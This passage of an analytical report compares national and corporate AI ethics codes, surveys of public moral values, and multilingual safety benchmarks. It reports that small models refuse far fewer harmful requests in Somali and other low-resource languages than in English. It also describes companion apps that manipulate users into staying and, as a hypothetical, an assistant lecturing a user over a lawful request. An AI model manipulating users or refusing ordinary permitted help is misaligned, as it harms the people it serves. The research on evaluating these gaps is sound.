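All five texts oppose manipulation, but they would apply quite differently to a companion app that begs a lonely man to stay whenever he says goodnight. The app would clearly break China's rules, which require a service to stop promptly when a user asks to leave and forbid it from keeping him there by continuing the conversation. The company must also remind him of the time after every two hours of continuous use. The EU's prohibition applies only if the manipulation distorts his behaviour in a way that causes significant harm or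 is likely to, which might be hard to show for a few late nights. OpenAI's red line refers to "targeted or scaled" manipulation but doesn't specify how many people must be affected for manipulation to count as scaled.

Laws can also contain similar rules for different reasons. *价值嵌入与程序防御* (辛, 2026), a study from Fudan University in Shanghai, compares a draft of the Chinese rules with laws on AI companions in New York and California. It finds that the American laws treat AI as a neutral tool and let adults decide what relationship they want with it, intervening mainly to prevent suicide and self-harm. The Chinese rules treat users as vulnerable and aim to protect their ties to other people. Both would require a company to respond if a user threatened suicide. They would probably differ on a healthy adult who chose to spend every evening with an app instead of with friends.

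The Chinese rules also put preventing a user's death ahead of keeping his confidence, while many codes leave this conflict unresolved. If a user shows clear signs of a threat to his life, the company must intervene and contact his guardian or emergency contact. A country that ranked confidentiality higher could reject this article while accepting all the others.

The texts conflict directly over political speech. A company in China must prevent its service from promoting "historical nihilism", an official term for accounts of the past that undermine the Communist Party's version. An assistant could obey every prohibition in the table by refusing to discuss politics, but its users would then lose access to information that governments should protect under UNESCO's Recommendation. China's government accepted both texts, so it presumably sees no contradiction between them.

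None of the five unconditionally guarantees the woman with cancer a truthful answer. The Chinese rules don't cover her hospital's assistant if it only answers questions. The EU's prohibition might apply if a false answer led her to miss treatment, but perhaps not if no treatment could help her. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes truthfulness as a default that explicit instructions can override. A hospital could give such an instruction, though other rules in the Spec might still prevent the lie. Anthropic gives her the best protection of the five because it ranks honesty well above helpfulness to the hospital and treats honesty as almost a hard constraint.

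### What agreement between texts leaves out

Counting AI codes alone understates agreement on the worst acts, because the drafters of an AI law may leave out a prohibition that another law covers. The weapons row lists only two companies, both Californian, that prohibit helping people make nerve agents, but 193 states have joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, which forbids them to help anyone acquire such weapons.

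Comparing published codes can also overstate agreement, because drafters read each other's work. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic's previous constitution, from 2023, drew principles from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and from Apple's terms of service. UNESCO's drafters also relied on the Universal Declaration. Both texts protect privacy, but they don't count as two independent signs that humanity values it, since both may have taken it from the Declaration. A better test would look for prohibitions that drafters reached from different sources, which may be true of the Chinese and American rules on suicide.

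The same words can also hide different practices. Governments agreed in the UNESCO Recommendation that nobody should use AI for mass surveillance. China's government runs a vast network of cameras, and British police scan crowds with live facial recognition. Officials in both countries would presumably deny that the Recommendation rules out these practices.

A published text also can't show whether ordinary people accept it. Ministers, lawyers and company staff wrote these five texts, although some developers have also consulted the public. And OpenAI acknowledges in the Model Spec that its production models don't yet fully reflect the document.

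### What OpenAI lets countries change

OpenAI has been the most explicit developer about what may vary from place to place. Its February 2026 policy, *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere*, explains that few countries can build the most capable models themselves, so most will need to adapt someone else's. OpenAI was already testing a version of ChatGPT for students in Estonia, with local curricula and teaching methods.

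Countries may change the system's language, accent and tone, and may have it reflect local laws, norms and values, but they may not change the red lines, which also apply when OpenAI works directly with a government. OpenAI also says that localisation of ChatGPT and its other consumer products "cannot change the substance or balance of facts presented". If a law requires the system to leave something out, it will tell the user in each affected response what type of information is missing and why, without revealing the information. It will also identify anything it has added.

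OpenAI's minimum standards have two levels. Its red lines state no exception for local law. To keep its promise, the company would have to refuse a government order to help persecute a minority. Its rule on facts is weaker. The October 2025 Model Spec forbids localisation from overriding any principle above the level of a guideline, "except as it relates to legal compliance". The February policy doesn't repeat those words, but its promise to label legally required omissions makes sense only if the exception still exists.

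The rule on facts also covers fewer products than the red lines do. OpenAI encourages, but doesn't require, outside developers and organisations that manage their own ChatGPT subscriptions to follow the extra principles. The Estonian pilot uses ChatGPT Edu, the version for schools and universities, which appears to be such a subscription. A hospital that built its own assistant on OpenAI's model would certainly count as an outside developer and wouldn't have to follow them. The rule therefore gives more protection to a woman who asks ChatGPT about her illness at home than to one who asks the hospital's assistant.

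### When a law conflicts with the facts

Laws that require silence conflict least with OpenAI's rule. Suppose six facts are relevant to a question about a past massacre, and three of them damage the government's reputation. If the law removes two of those three, every remaining statement is true, but the answer now has one damaging fact against three others. The notice doesn't restore the balance, but the user learns from it that something is missing and has a reason to look elsewhere, much as a patient learns from a referral that she has something to discuss with her doctor.

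A government may forbid OpenAI from telling users that it has omitted information. India's 2009 rules on blocking online content, for example, require strict confidentiality about blocking requests. A general notice that "the law requires us to omit some information" might be allowed even if a notice naming the subject is not. If the general notice were also illegal, OpenAI would have to break the law, break its promise to notify users, or stop answering questions on the subject in that country.

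Laws that require a particular statement are harder to accommodate. Indian law punishes people who publish maps that contradict the official ones, which show all of Jammu and Kashmir as part of India. Pakistan's official map shows the same region as part of Pakistan. An assistant can't draw one map for students in both countries that satisfies both governments. But it can explain in both places who claims the region and who controls each part, and it can decline to draw the map in India and say why. The assistant would then be omitting the required statement instead of making it, and OpenAI's policy allows that kind of omission.

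This solution works only where the law lets the assistant stay silent. If a government required every assistant to affirm the official version of a disputed event, OpenAI could add that statement and label it as a legal requirement, so that the assistant wouldn't be asserting the claim as its own. If the government didn't allow the label, OpenAI could keep its rule on facts only by withdrawing the product or blocking the subject.

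An assistant can therefore follow the rule and obey conflicting national laws, as long as each law allows either silence or an honest label. It can't do both if a law demands an unmarked falsehood, and OpenAI's exception for legal compliance leaves some doubt about what the company would do in that case. A firmer rule would follow Kawagoe, the Tokyo doctor, and let the law silence the assistant but never make it lie.

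### Calls for red lines at the United Nations

Campaigners want governments to agree on limits for AI instead of leaving them to companies. They launched the Global Call for AI Red Lines in September 2025, as world leaders met at the UN General Assembly. It asked governments to agree on red lines, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. More than 200 prominent people signed it, including ten Nobel laureates. The organisers suggested examples, such as keeping AI out of nuclear command, but left the choice of red lines to governments. The signatures are evidence that many experts want an agreement, but they don't commit any state to one.

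Governments agreed by consensus in the UN General Assembly to hold an annual forum on AI governance. The United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* describes it as a place for every country to discuss cooperation and share lessons. *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), a post on the *European Journal of International Law*'s blog, EJIL: Talk!, reports that the first meeting, in Geneva on 6–7 July 2026, drew more than 4,200 participants from nearly 170 states. The next meeting will be in New York in May 2027.

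The statements from Geneva suggest that human rights may be a less obvious starting point than Gabriel hoped. The EU, Australia and Uruguay all called for human-centred AI grounded in international human rights law. The Group of 77 and China, which speaks for most developing countries, didn't mention human rights, dignity or freedom. Türkiye and Japan didn't mention human rights either. EJIL: Talk! concludes that governments disagree about the need for a rights-based approach, and finds more agreement on giving every country access to the technology.

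But leaving a phrase out of a statement doesn't mean rejecting it. Uruguay included human rights in its own statement, but it also belongs to the Group of 77, which left them out. A joint statement for well over a hundred countries may omit something that most of them support. Japan has ratified the main human rights treaties and may have wanted to talk about something else.

Two senior UN officials have since asked for more. Arete News' *U.N. rights chief pushes AI ‘red lines’ as nations compete* (2026) reports that on 7 September 2026 Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, called on governments to agree on red lines and set up independent checks on AI safety. He can press governments to act but has no power to make rules for them. He directed the appeal particularly at governments that host AI companies or take part in their supply chains, and planned to write to the companies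 as well. At the time, countries were bringing competing proposals on AI to the UN Human Rights Council.

Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that UN Secretary-General António Guterres, addressing the Security Council on 24 November, urged countries to agree on common baselines for the most advanced systems and shared methods for evaluating and verifying their risks. He was still asking for agreement on baselines five weeks before the campaigners' deadline for an agreement on red lines. He also wanted humans to keep control of life-and-death decisions and governments to start negotiating a binding treaty on lethal autonomous weapons. UNESCO's members had already accepted the principle about life-and-death decisions in 2021, without making it binding.

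## What surveys and public exercises show

Governments and companies can write a code for AI without asking the people it will affect. To learn those people's views, researchers have studied what societies already praise and condemn, though people may hold a machine to different rules. Researchers have also asked people about AI directly, and a few developers have let members of the public help choose the rules.

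### What sixty societies praise

Anthropologists' records give the widest view of shared moral norms. *Is It Good to Cooperate?* (Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse, 2019) used them to test a theory that morality consists of solutions to the problems of living together. If the theory is right, every culture should approve of seven kinds of cooperation: helping family, helping one's group, returning favours and injuries, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed resources, and respecting property.

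The team worked from ethnographies, which anthropologists write after living among a people, rather than questionnaires. They searched an archive and collected 3,460 paragraphs about 60 societies, from the Maasai to the Highland Scots. Two of the researchers read every paragraph and noted whether people regarded any of the seven behaviours as morally good or bad. A third reader, who didn't know what the theory predicted, then read the 1,426 paragraphs the first two found relevant.

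In 961 of the 962 observations, people approved of the cooperative behaviour. The exception came from Chuuk, a group of islands in Micronesia, where people reportedly admired open theft because it showed that the thief wasn't afraid of anyone. In seven other paragraphs, people on Chuuk approved of respect for property.

The records often didn't mention a behaviour. The readers found approval of respecting property in 54 of the 60 societies, of helping family in 47, of deferring to superiors in 35, and of dividing disputed resources in only 9. Curry and colleagues attribute much of this to patchy records, since they tended to find more of the seven behaviours in societies with more paragraphs in the archive. Their method also made approval rather easy to find, because a bare mention of "property rights" counted. The readers barely agreed at first on dividing resources (a kappa of 0.14), mostly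 because the third reader had included ordinary sharing, and they settled these differences by discussion.

In *Moral universals*, Alfano, Cheong and Curry (2024) later used software to look for the same values in records of 256 societies. They again found most of the seven values in most societies, with minor differences by region and by how people obtained their food. But the records came from the same archive, so if its anthropologists tended to overlook something, the larger sample would miss it too.

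Neither study tested the rules that matter most to the woman with cancer. The seven values don't include honesty or not hurting people, and Curry and colleagues leave truth-telling to later research. In a comment published with the 2019 paper, the psychologist Paul Bloom guesses that anyone who punched a stranger in the face would face serious blame in any community. He suggests that not hurting people might be closer to the core of morality than bravery or respect for possessions.

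The team also couldn't measure from the records how strongly people held a value, or what people did when two values conflicted. They had the impression that societies ranked the values differently, with some putting family ahead of the group and others putting the group first. So two societies that both praise helping one's family could still disagree about what the woman's sons may ask of the hospital.

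These are also norms for people, and some may not carry over to AI. Many societies admire a man who sides with his family in a dispute, but an AI system has no family, and few users would want it to side with its manufacturer.

### Whom should the car hit?

In *The Moral Machine experiment*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) asked people about machines, but in a very unusual situation. Visitors to their website saw a self-driving car whose brakes had failed and had to choose which of two groups would die. The scenes varied nine factors, including the number of characters, their age, sex, fitness and social status, and whether pedestrians were crossing legally. The site went viral, and 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories made about 40 million decisions.

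Visitors most strongly preferred to spare humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. They spared younger characters 49 percentage points more often than older ones, averaged over everything else in the scenes.

The team then scored the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents on each of the nine preferences and grouped countries with similar scores, which produced three clusters. The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe. The Eastern cluster includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. The Southern cluster consists of Latin America, France and some territories with French influence. The preference for sparing the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster than in the other two. In the Southern cluster, the preference for sparing humans over pets was weaker and the preference for sparing women was stronger. Only the moderate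 preference for sparing people who were crossing legally and the weak preference for sparing pedestrians over passengers were about equally strong in all three clusters.

The visitors chose to take part. Awad and colleagues think they probably resemble the internet-connected, tech-savvy people who are interested in driverless cars, and warn policymakers not to treat the results as definitive. One country had 448,125 respondents and another had 101, but the clustering gave them equal weight. The clusters roughly match an earlier cultural map by other researchers, so they probably don't just reflect who happened to visit the site. But we can't infer from this match what people without internet access would have chosen.

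Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, objected to how the Moral Machine experiment framed its questions. Visitors to the website could show a preference for sparing women over men, but couldn't ask the car to ignore the difference. When Bigman and Gray let people say that cars should treat everyone equally, most did.

A German government commission had already proposed in 2017 that cars must not distinguish between people by age or other personal features. Someone who spared the child on the website could still support that rule, because choosing a victim in one imaginary crash is different from wanting manufacturers to rank everyone by age. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about a minimum standard, which mostly prohibits things that a system can decline to do. It is more useful for the rare cases in which every option breaks a rule, where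 it suggests that people in different cultures would rank the rules differently.

### What people want from AI systems

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), Kirk and colleagues recruited 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers to talk to 21 AI models and rate the answers. The participants came from 75 countries and often discussed gender, religion and politics, according to *VAL-Bench* (2025). Before the conversations, they described their backgrounds and what they wanted from a model. The dataset links each rating to a profile of the person who gave it, and Kirk and colleagues found that it matters whose ratings a developer uses. But only the British and American samples matched a national census, so English-speaking crowdworkers in other countries may differ a lot from the rest of the population there.

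*How Culture Shapes What People Want From AI* (2024), by researchers at Stanford, looks for the reasons behind such differences. It contrasts a view of the self as independent of its surroundings, common among European Americans, with a view of the self as connected to them, common in China. Chinese respondents thought it less important to control AI, and more important to connect with it, than European Americans did. African Americans' answers resembled those of both groups in some ways. The researchers call these findings preliminary. If later studies confirm them, a rule about human control might have weaker support in China, though people who don't care about controlling an assistant day to day may still want to be able to switch it off.

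Large polls reach more people but tend to ask about general attitudes. Ipsos (2026) surveyed 32 countries and found that 52% of people under 35 were nervous about AI and 56% were excited about it, so some must have been both. UNDP's *2025 Global Survey on AI and Human Development* (2025) covered 21 countries and 36 languages. Governments can learn from such polls how hopeful the public is, but hopeful and worried people might want the same rules.

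The Collective Intelligence Project, which works on involving the public in decisions about AI, asks more specific questions in a series called Global Dialogues. Its *2025 Global Dialogues Index* covers seven rounds with more than 6,000 people in 70 countries. In a round on AI agents, which act on a user's behalf, nearly half of respondents wanted stricter rules for AI than for ordinary apps. Most held the builders primarily responsible, rather than users or regulators, according to the project's *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)*. In an eighth round, described in its *Built on Shared Knowledge*, the project asked 1,041 people in 64 countries how to share the wealth that AI creates, which is a matter for governments rather than a standard for how AI systems behave.

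The Collective Intelligence Project's *A global snapshot of trust and AI* reports that respondents trusted only family doctors and public research institutions more than their AI chatbots. This is a reason for the hospital's assistant to refer patients to a doctor. It also suggests that many patients would believe the assistant if it told them their scan was clear.

The Collective Intelligence Project described one round as a stratified representative sample of 1,000 people in about 70 countries. A simple random sample of that size estimates world opinion to within about 3 percentage points. But it averages only about 14 people per country, which gives each national estimate a margin of error of about 26 points. A single round can therefore show that a view is common worldwide, but not that it is common in each country. Asking the same question in all seven rounds would raise the average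 to about 86 people per country and reduce the margin to about 11 points.

### Letting the public choose the rules

*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2023 exercise in which Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked members of the public to draft a constitution for an AI model. About 1,000 Americans voted on proposals for how an AI system should behave and could add their own. The organisers used the votes to select proposals, then grouped them, rewrote them as principles and trained a model on the result.

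Most proposals won wide agreement. The public's principles overlapped with about half of Anthropic's own, and put more emphasis on objectivity and on access for people with disabilities. One disagreement, familiar from the dispute over Asian values, was about whether the common good should come before individual rights. Voters fell into two main groups of opinion, and the organisers left out proposals to put either the common good or individual liberty first because they didn't win support from both groups.

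*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) calls this process a kind of majority rule, but the scoring gave the smaller group some protection. Huang and colleagues gave each proposal a score roughly equal to the share of one group that agreed with it multiplied by the share of the other group that did. A proposal with 90% support in one group and 50% in the other would score 0.45, while one with 70% in both would score 0.49 and rank higher, even if the first group were much larger. The scoring gave no such protection to people who disagreed with both groups.

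The model performed about as well as one trained on Anthropic's own constitution. It was an experiment rather than a product, though Anthropic later added a principle on disability rights from the exercise to the constitution for Claude 3. All the voters were American, so the results showed agreement between groups within one country. Organisers could also score agreement between countries by multiplying their levels of support, but the scores would be hard to interpret, since a rule with 90% support in each of ten countries would score only 0.35. The lowest level of support in any country would be easier to understand.

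OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) covered more countries. The company recruited about 1,000 people living in 19 countries, about a third of them in the United States. All could read English, though they could explain their choices in their own language. Each participant ranked four possible answers to between 5 and 20 sensitive prompts, rather than voting on rules. OpenAI also had its GPT-5 Thinking model rank the same answers by applying the Model Spec.

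Participants agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. They agreed most on honesty, fairness and objectivity, and disagreed most about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The figure measures agreement with the rankings, so it doesn't show that 80% of participants support OpenAI's rules. It also seems to count pairs of answers, in which case random rankings would agree half the time. OpenAI acknowledges that the Spec leaves much open to interpretation, and that the ranking model had been trained on data about human preferences, which probably influenced how the model interpreted the Spec.

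OpenAI adopted some of the changes that the results suggested. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) reports that the adopted changes concerned political content. OpenAI chose not to allow erotica for adults or political material tailored to particular audiences. Its reviewers considered, for example, whether permissive rules could enable large-scale manipulation, which participants judging one conversation at a time had little reason to think about.

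OpenAI also says that public input is less likely to change rules that rank higher in the Spec. This is defensible for rules against catastrophic harm, but it gave participants the least influence over the part that most resembles a minimum standard. OpenAI didn't check its final proposals with participants and left the cultural divides among them for later research. It has since released a dataset called CoVal, in which participants wrote what they wanted a model to do and avoid in each case. OpenAI hopes this will show which values, such as caution and helpfulness, people are weighing when they disagree.

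*Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* (Weidinger, McKee and colleagues, 2023) tested whether real people choose as Rawls expected. In five studies, 2,508 people chose a principle for an AI assistant. In the online game that Google DeepMind (2023) describes, each participant and three computer players gathered wood in separate territories, some with more trees than others. The assistant could either maximise the group's harvest or help the player who was worst off. Participants who didn't know which territory they would have were more likely to choose helping the worst-off. Their politics and attitudes to risk did not adequately explain this. They also mentioned fairness more often and were more likely to keep to their choice after learning which territory was theirs.

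The result favours Rawls over Harsanyi, but other psychologists have found the opposite with moral dilemmas. In seven experiments with 6,261 people, imagining that they might be any of the people affected led participants to favour the greater good. People's choices behind the veil may therefore depend on the problem they face. In PsyPost's *DeepMind scientists demonstrate the value of using the veil of ignorance* (2023), Weidinger's team say they would like the experiment repeated in a wide range of cultures.

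### What the question means and who answers it

The Moral Machine experiment had an unusually good check on whether translation affected its results. Some visitors relied on the pictures and never opened the written descriptions, and their choices produced the same clusters. Surveys about rules depend on translators because pictures can't convey a word like "manipulate" clearly enough. PRISM and OpenAI's exercise avoided much of this problem by recruiting people who knew English, but this excluded most of the world's population.

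Online samples can exaggerate agreement in a similar way. Suppose 60% of a country's adults are online, and 90% of them accept a rule, but only 50% of offline adults do. An online survey would report 90% support when the true figure is 74%. Weighting the answers by age and sex wouldn't correct this if online and offline adults of the same age and sex hold different views.

Abstract wording is unclear even when everyone speaks the same language. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) found that 79% of the alignment papers it reviewed neither defined nor described what they meant by "values", although 90% treated values as measurable. A survey that asks only whether AI should be honest likewise leaves "honest" undefined. To find out whether people like the sons in the hospital accept a rule against deceiving patients, researchers would have to describe the scan, the patient's question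 and the assistant's possible answers.

Respondents also can't choose an answer that nobody offers them. *Cultivating Pluralism in Algorithmic Monoculture* argues that developers should generate contrasting answers, so that people with different values can choose answers that reflect them. Its dataset, collected this way, contains 233,319 comparisons from people in five countries. If all the candidate answers had been cautious in the same way, people could have agreed about which was best without sharing many values.

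### When 80% accept a rule

Even if 80% of adults in every country accepted a rule, a fifth would still reject it. In a country with 50 million adults, that is 10 million people.

A national figure for support doesn't show who rejects the rule. If a minority community makes up 15% of the population and only 20% of its members accept the rule, national support will be 80% if about 91% of everyone else accepts it. In another country with the same figure, the dissenters might be spread across the whole population. Researchers can tell these cases apart only if they survey enough members of each minority, and a national sample of 1,000 would include only about 150 people from this community.

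Strong support for each rule can also hide opposition to the whole list. If ten rules each have 80% support and people judge each one independently, only about 11% will accept all ten. If the same 20% reject every rule, the other 80% will accept all ten. The percentages for each rule are identical in both cases, so a survey about a minimum standard should also ask people whether they accept the complete list.

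People who vote against a rule may still be willing to accept it. For example, someone might prefer the assistant to read out every result but still find referral to a doctor acceptable. An overlapping consensus needs this kind of acceptance, but most of the studies measure which option people like best. It would be better to ask people whether they could accept the rule if it applied to everyone, including themselves and their parents.

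### Which rules have the most support

| Candidate rule | Support | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Be honest and admit uncertainty | High agreement in the study by OpenAI | It left differences between cultures for later research |
| Be fair and objective | High agreement in the same study; Americans emphasised objectivity in their constitution | People may mean different things by "fair" |
| Respect people's property | Curry and colleagues found approval in 54 of 60 societies | Little, but the records concern how people treat each other |
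| Put human lives before animals' | One of the three strongest preferences that Awad and colleagues found | Weaker in the Southern cluster |
| Save the young before the old | Also one of the three strongest | Weaker in the Eastern cluster; the German commission opposed it |
| Help the worst-off first | More popular with people who didn't know their own position | Less popular with people who did |
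| Keep people in control of AI | European Americans gave it more importance | Chinese respondents gave it less |
| Restrict political and sexual content | OpenAI's current rules restrict some of it | OpenAI's participants often disagreed with the Spec here |
| Put the common good before individual rights, or the reverse | Some Americans supported each | Neither won over both groups of opinion |

Among rules for how an AI system should treat its user, honesty has the best support. But OpenAI's participants mostly judged whether a model should express uncertainty and avoid overstepping its role, which is quite different from judging whether it should lie to a patient at her family's request. The disclosure surveys are more relevant to that case, but they were about doctors rather than AI systems.

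Researchers could test the rule about the scan directly by describing the case to people in, say, ten countries. They would ask some respondents to imagine being the patient and others her relatives, since the Turkish caregivers wanted different things in the two positions. If support were around 80%, estimating it to within 3 percentage points would require nearly 700 people per country, or about 7,000 in all. The Global Dialogues reached almost that many in seven rounds.

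## How AI systems behave across languages and countries

Even if people in every country accepted the rule about the scan, the hospital's assistant might follow it in English but not in Somali. Researchers can find this out only by testing the assistant in each language.

A system can fail across cultures in several ways. It may violate the minimum standards in some languages, for example by lying about scan results only to Somali speakers. It may treat one culture's customs as if they were the minimum standards, and tell a Korean family that it is wrong to hear the news together. Or it may refuse lawful and harmless local requests. A woman in Uruguay, where cannabis is legal, might ask how to register the plants she grows at home and get a lecture about drugs.

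A single safety score can mix up these failures. If a developer made its system refuse more requests in Somali, dangerous answers would become rarer, but Somali speakers with ordinary questions would get less help.

Researchers mostly use three kinds of test. They put the same request to a system in several languages, write requests whose harm depends on local law or custom, or give the system an opinion survey and compare its answers with those of people in a particular country. Repeating the same request in different languages is the most direct test of a minimum standard, because the right answer shouldn't depend on the language.

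### The same request in several languages

In the strongest models, differences in safety between languages have become hard to detect. *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026) compares models' safety scores on 670 English prompts with their scores on 2,680 prompts in four languages, including English. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored a perfect 1.00 on both. The other twelve models scored 0.03 lower on average across the four languages than in English. Gemini 2.5 Flash dropped the most, from 0.65 to 0.53. Since the lower figure includes English, its average in the other three languages must have been about 0.49. For some models, low safety scores in English were a bigger problem than the drop across languages. Mistral Large scored 0.20 in English and 0.17 across the four languages.

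Small models that anyone can download still show a clear safety gap between English and other languages. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) reports that Llama-3.1-8B gave no unsafe answers to 75 prompts in English, but between five and eight in each of five other languages, or 35 out of 375 in all (9.3%). The result for any one language is uncertain. If the model were equally safe in English and Tagalog, a difference of five unsafe answers to none would still appear by chance about 6% of the time. One machine translated the prompts and another labelled the answers, and no Yoruba speaker checked the six answers behind the highest rate.

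The gap is much wider in *SomaliBench Eval* (2026), which gave four small models 100 prompts in each language.

| Model | Refused in English | Refused in Somali |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 100% | 60% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 96% | 25% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100% | 7% |
| Aya-23-8B | 83% | 5% |

A model that doesn't refuse a harmful request may still fail to give dangerous help. If its Somali is poor, for example, its reply may be nonsense. But developers can't rely on poor language skills as a safeguard.

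*IndicSafe* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026) tested models in 12 South Asian languages, which more than 1.2 billion people speak. It reports that safety judgements agreed across languages for only 12.8% of prompts. If that figure counts only prompts on which all twelve languages agree, it could be this low even if each language independently gave the usual verdict 84% of the time, since 0.84¹² is about 0.12. It is more worrying that the share of safe answers varied by more than 17% between languages.

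AI models are sometimes safer in another language than in English. In *ROK-FORTRESS*, Lee, Maurya and colleagues (2026) tested models on 1,235 harmful requests about weapons, political violence, crime and sensitive information. When a request mentioned particular places or institutions, they wrote it in both English and Korean, with a US and a South Korean setting in each language. These four versions let them separate the effects of language and setting, which translation alone doesn't allow. The models gave less harmful information in Korean than in English, though for some models a Korean setting reduced the difference. When the team put the requests plainly, closed models were still slightly more careful in Korean than in English, but open models were less careful.

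Most of these tests use single requests, whereas a patient may talk to the hospital's assistant for an hour. *PowerBench* (2026) cites a study by Marx and Dunaiski in which language affected harmful output in longer conversations but not in single requests.

### What the safety institutes found

Government bodies have also run multilingual tests. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes one led by Singapore's AI safety institute, with participants from Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and Britain. They tested two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages, including Farsi, Telugu and Kiswahili. The prompts covered privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property, and attempts to make a system ignore its instructions.

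On average, 85.1% of one model's responses were acceptable, compared with 73.7% of the other's. The report doesn't identify which was which. Results in most languages were slightly worse than in English, and all were within about 10 to 15% of the English results. On privacy, English results were worse than those in the best of the other languages, by about 8% for one model and 14% for the other. The choice of model could matter more than the choice of language. In Kiswahili, the two models' results differed by as much as 31 percentage points in some categories.

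Acceptable responses had to be both relevant and safe, so the unacceptable ones included gibberish as well as dangerous advice. The institutes also based their results on a single run in each language, and both models were already fairly old. Their exercise is therefore more useful as a guide to method than as a description of current systems.

Singapore had earlier tried a less scripted approach. In November and December 2024, its media development authority and Humane Intelligence invited people to look for stereotypes in four models, using English and regional languages. More than 350 people in nine countries took part, according to Singapore AISI's *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages Evaluation Report*. Local participants can find insults that a translated list of prompts would miss, but their results are harder to compare across countries. The institutes'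 next joint exercise was about testing AI agents. South Korea's institute has since contributed to the work by Lee and colleagues.

The gap between languages used to be much larger. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) cites a 2023 study in which a widely used model's safeguards failed for under 1% of unsafe prompts in English and 79% in low-resource languages, which have little digital text. Another team found that prompts in low-resource languages were about three times as likely to produce harmful content as prompts in high-resource ones, even when users meant no harm.

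### When an average hides a breach

If a system breaks a rule 1% of the time in nine languages and 20% of the time in a tenth, its average failure rate across the ten languages is 2.9%, which might look tolerable. Weighting the average by the number of users can obscure the problem further. If only 1% of users speak the tenth language, the weighted average is about 1.2%, but the system still breaks the rule one time in five for those users. A minimum standard is supposed to protect every user, so testers should publish the rate for each language and judge the system by the worst one.

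The worst result can also mislead, because chance alone will make some language look bad. If a system had a true failure rate of 5% in each of ten languages and testers ran 100 trials per language, the worst language would typically show eight or nine failures. Testers should therefore retest that language with new prompts before concluding that the system does worse in it.

A test with no failures only sets an upper limit on the failure rate, which is about 1% at 95% confidence after 300 independent trials. To set the same limit for all ten languages at once, testers would need about 530 trials without a failure in each, because every extra language adds another chance of missing a failure rate above 1%. Running 30 prompts ten times each is not equivalent to running 300 different prompts, because it covers only 30 situations.

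Perfect scores in recent tests also leave room for failures. A model that refused all 100 English prompts in *SomaliBench Eval* might have a true refusal rate of only 96%. Scores in *AIR-BENCH Live* are rounded to two decimal places, so a 1.00 could include as many as 13 complete failures in 2,680 prompts. How much those failures matter depends on the rule being tested, because clumsy answers about privacy would be a nuisance, while usable answers about nerve agents could be catastrophic.

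### Harm that depends on where the user is

Translating a test into other languages works for a rule against helping murderers, but not for rules that belong to one country. In *ScopeBench*, Liang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can tell universal norms from culture-specific ones. They collected 3,323 norms, all stated in English. They labelled 975 as universal, such as the ban on torture, and 2,348 as culture-specific, such as the rule in China against standing chopsticks upright in a bowl of rice.

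In one test, 21 models labelled norms as universal or local. No model called more than 8% of the local norms universal, but the models differed widely in how often they called universal norms local. Llama 4 Scout did so for 0.2% of the universal norms, and GPT-4.1 did so for 70%.

The models then assessed plausible statements that misstated whether a norm was local or universal. They accepted the mistake or added another for 2% to 17% of statements that presented a local norm as universal, and for 44% to 87% of statements that presented a universal norm as local. Skill at labelling norms did not predict skill at catching these mistakes. The six models that labelled at least 97% of norms correctly still went wrong on 40% to 42% of all the statements.

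In this test, the models were much more likely to treat a shared protection as a local custom than to impose Western customs on everyone. Critics of a global minimum worry about imposed customs, but the opposite error is also dangerous, because a system that regards the ban on torture as one country's preference may not apply it elsewhere.

But Liang and colleagues call a response "harmful" if it accepts a wrong claim about who a norm applies to, even if nobody would get hurt. The wording of the claims also matters, because agreeing that Danes condemn torture doesn't imply that anyone else may practise it. Some of the supposed mistakes may be correct. The models often accepted statements that attributed a norm to a neighbouring country (41% to 71% of the time), but neighbours share many customs. People in Japan and some neighbouring countries, for example, avoid standing chopsticks upright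 in rice.

The labels also depend on a judgement about which norms are universal. Liang and colleagues took their universal norms from sources such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, medical ethics and existing safety tests, and kept a norm only if at least two of three annotators confirmed its label. They discarded 1,022 of 4,345 candidates, nearly a quarter, for lack of a majority. The discarded norms are probably the ones that cause the most trouble for people writing a minimum standard. If a rule about telling patients their diagnosis were on the universal list, a model would lose marks for pointing out that families disagree about it.

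A system also needs to notice local customs when they matter to the user. *XL-SafetyBench* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) contains 100 everyday requests for each of ten countries, each with a culturally awkward detail hidden in it. A user in France, for example, might plan to thank someone with chrysanthemums, which people there associate with death. Gemini 3.1 Pro pointed out such problems in 76% of cases, Claude Opus 4.6 in 73% and Llama 4 Maverick in only 12%. The average rate across ten leading models was 70% for the United States, 39% for Türkiye and 38% for India.

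The models could often recognise the custom but failed to apply it. When Choi and colleagues raised the same sensitivities in short, direct questions, the average rose from 50% to 83%. Building a model for one country didn't solve the problem either, since most of the 27 national models detected fewer than 15% of the hidden details and several detected none.

Recommending the wrong flowers does not breach a minimum standard. These failures are mostly cases where AI systems vary their behaviour less than people would want. Some scenarios are more serious because they involve laws against blasphemy or insulting a monarch, and a user who gets no warning could be imprisoned. A system can warn the user about such a law without endorsing it or helping anyone enforce it.

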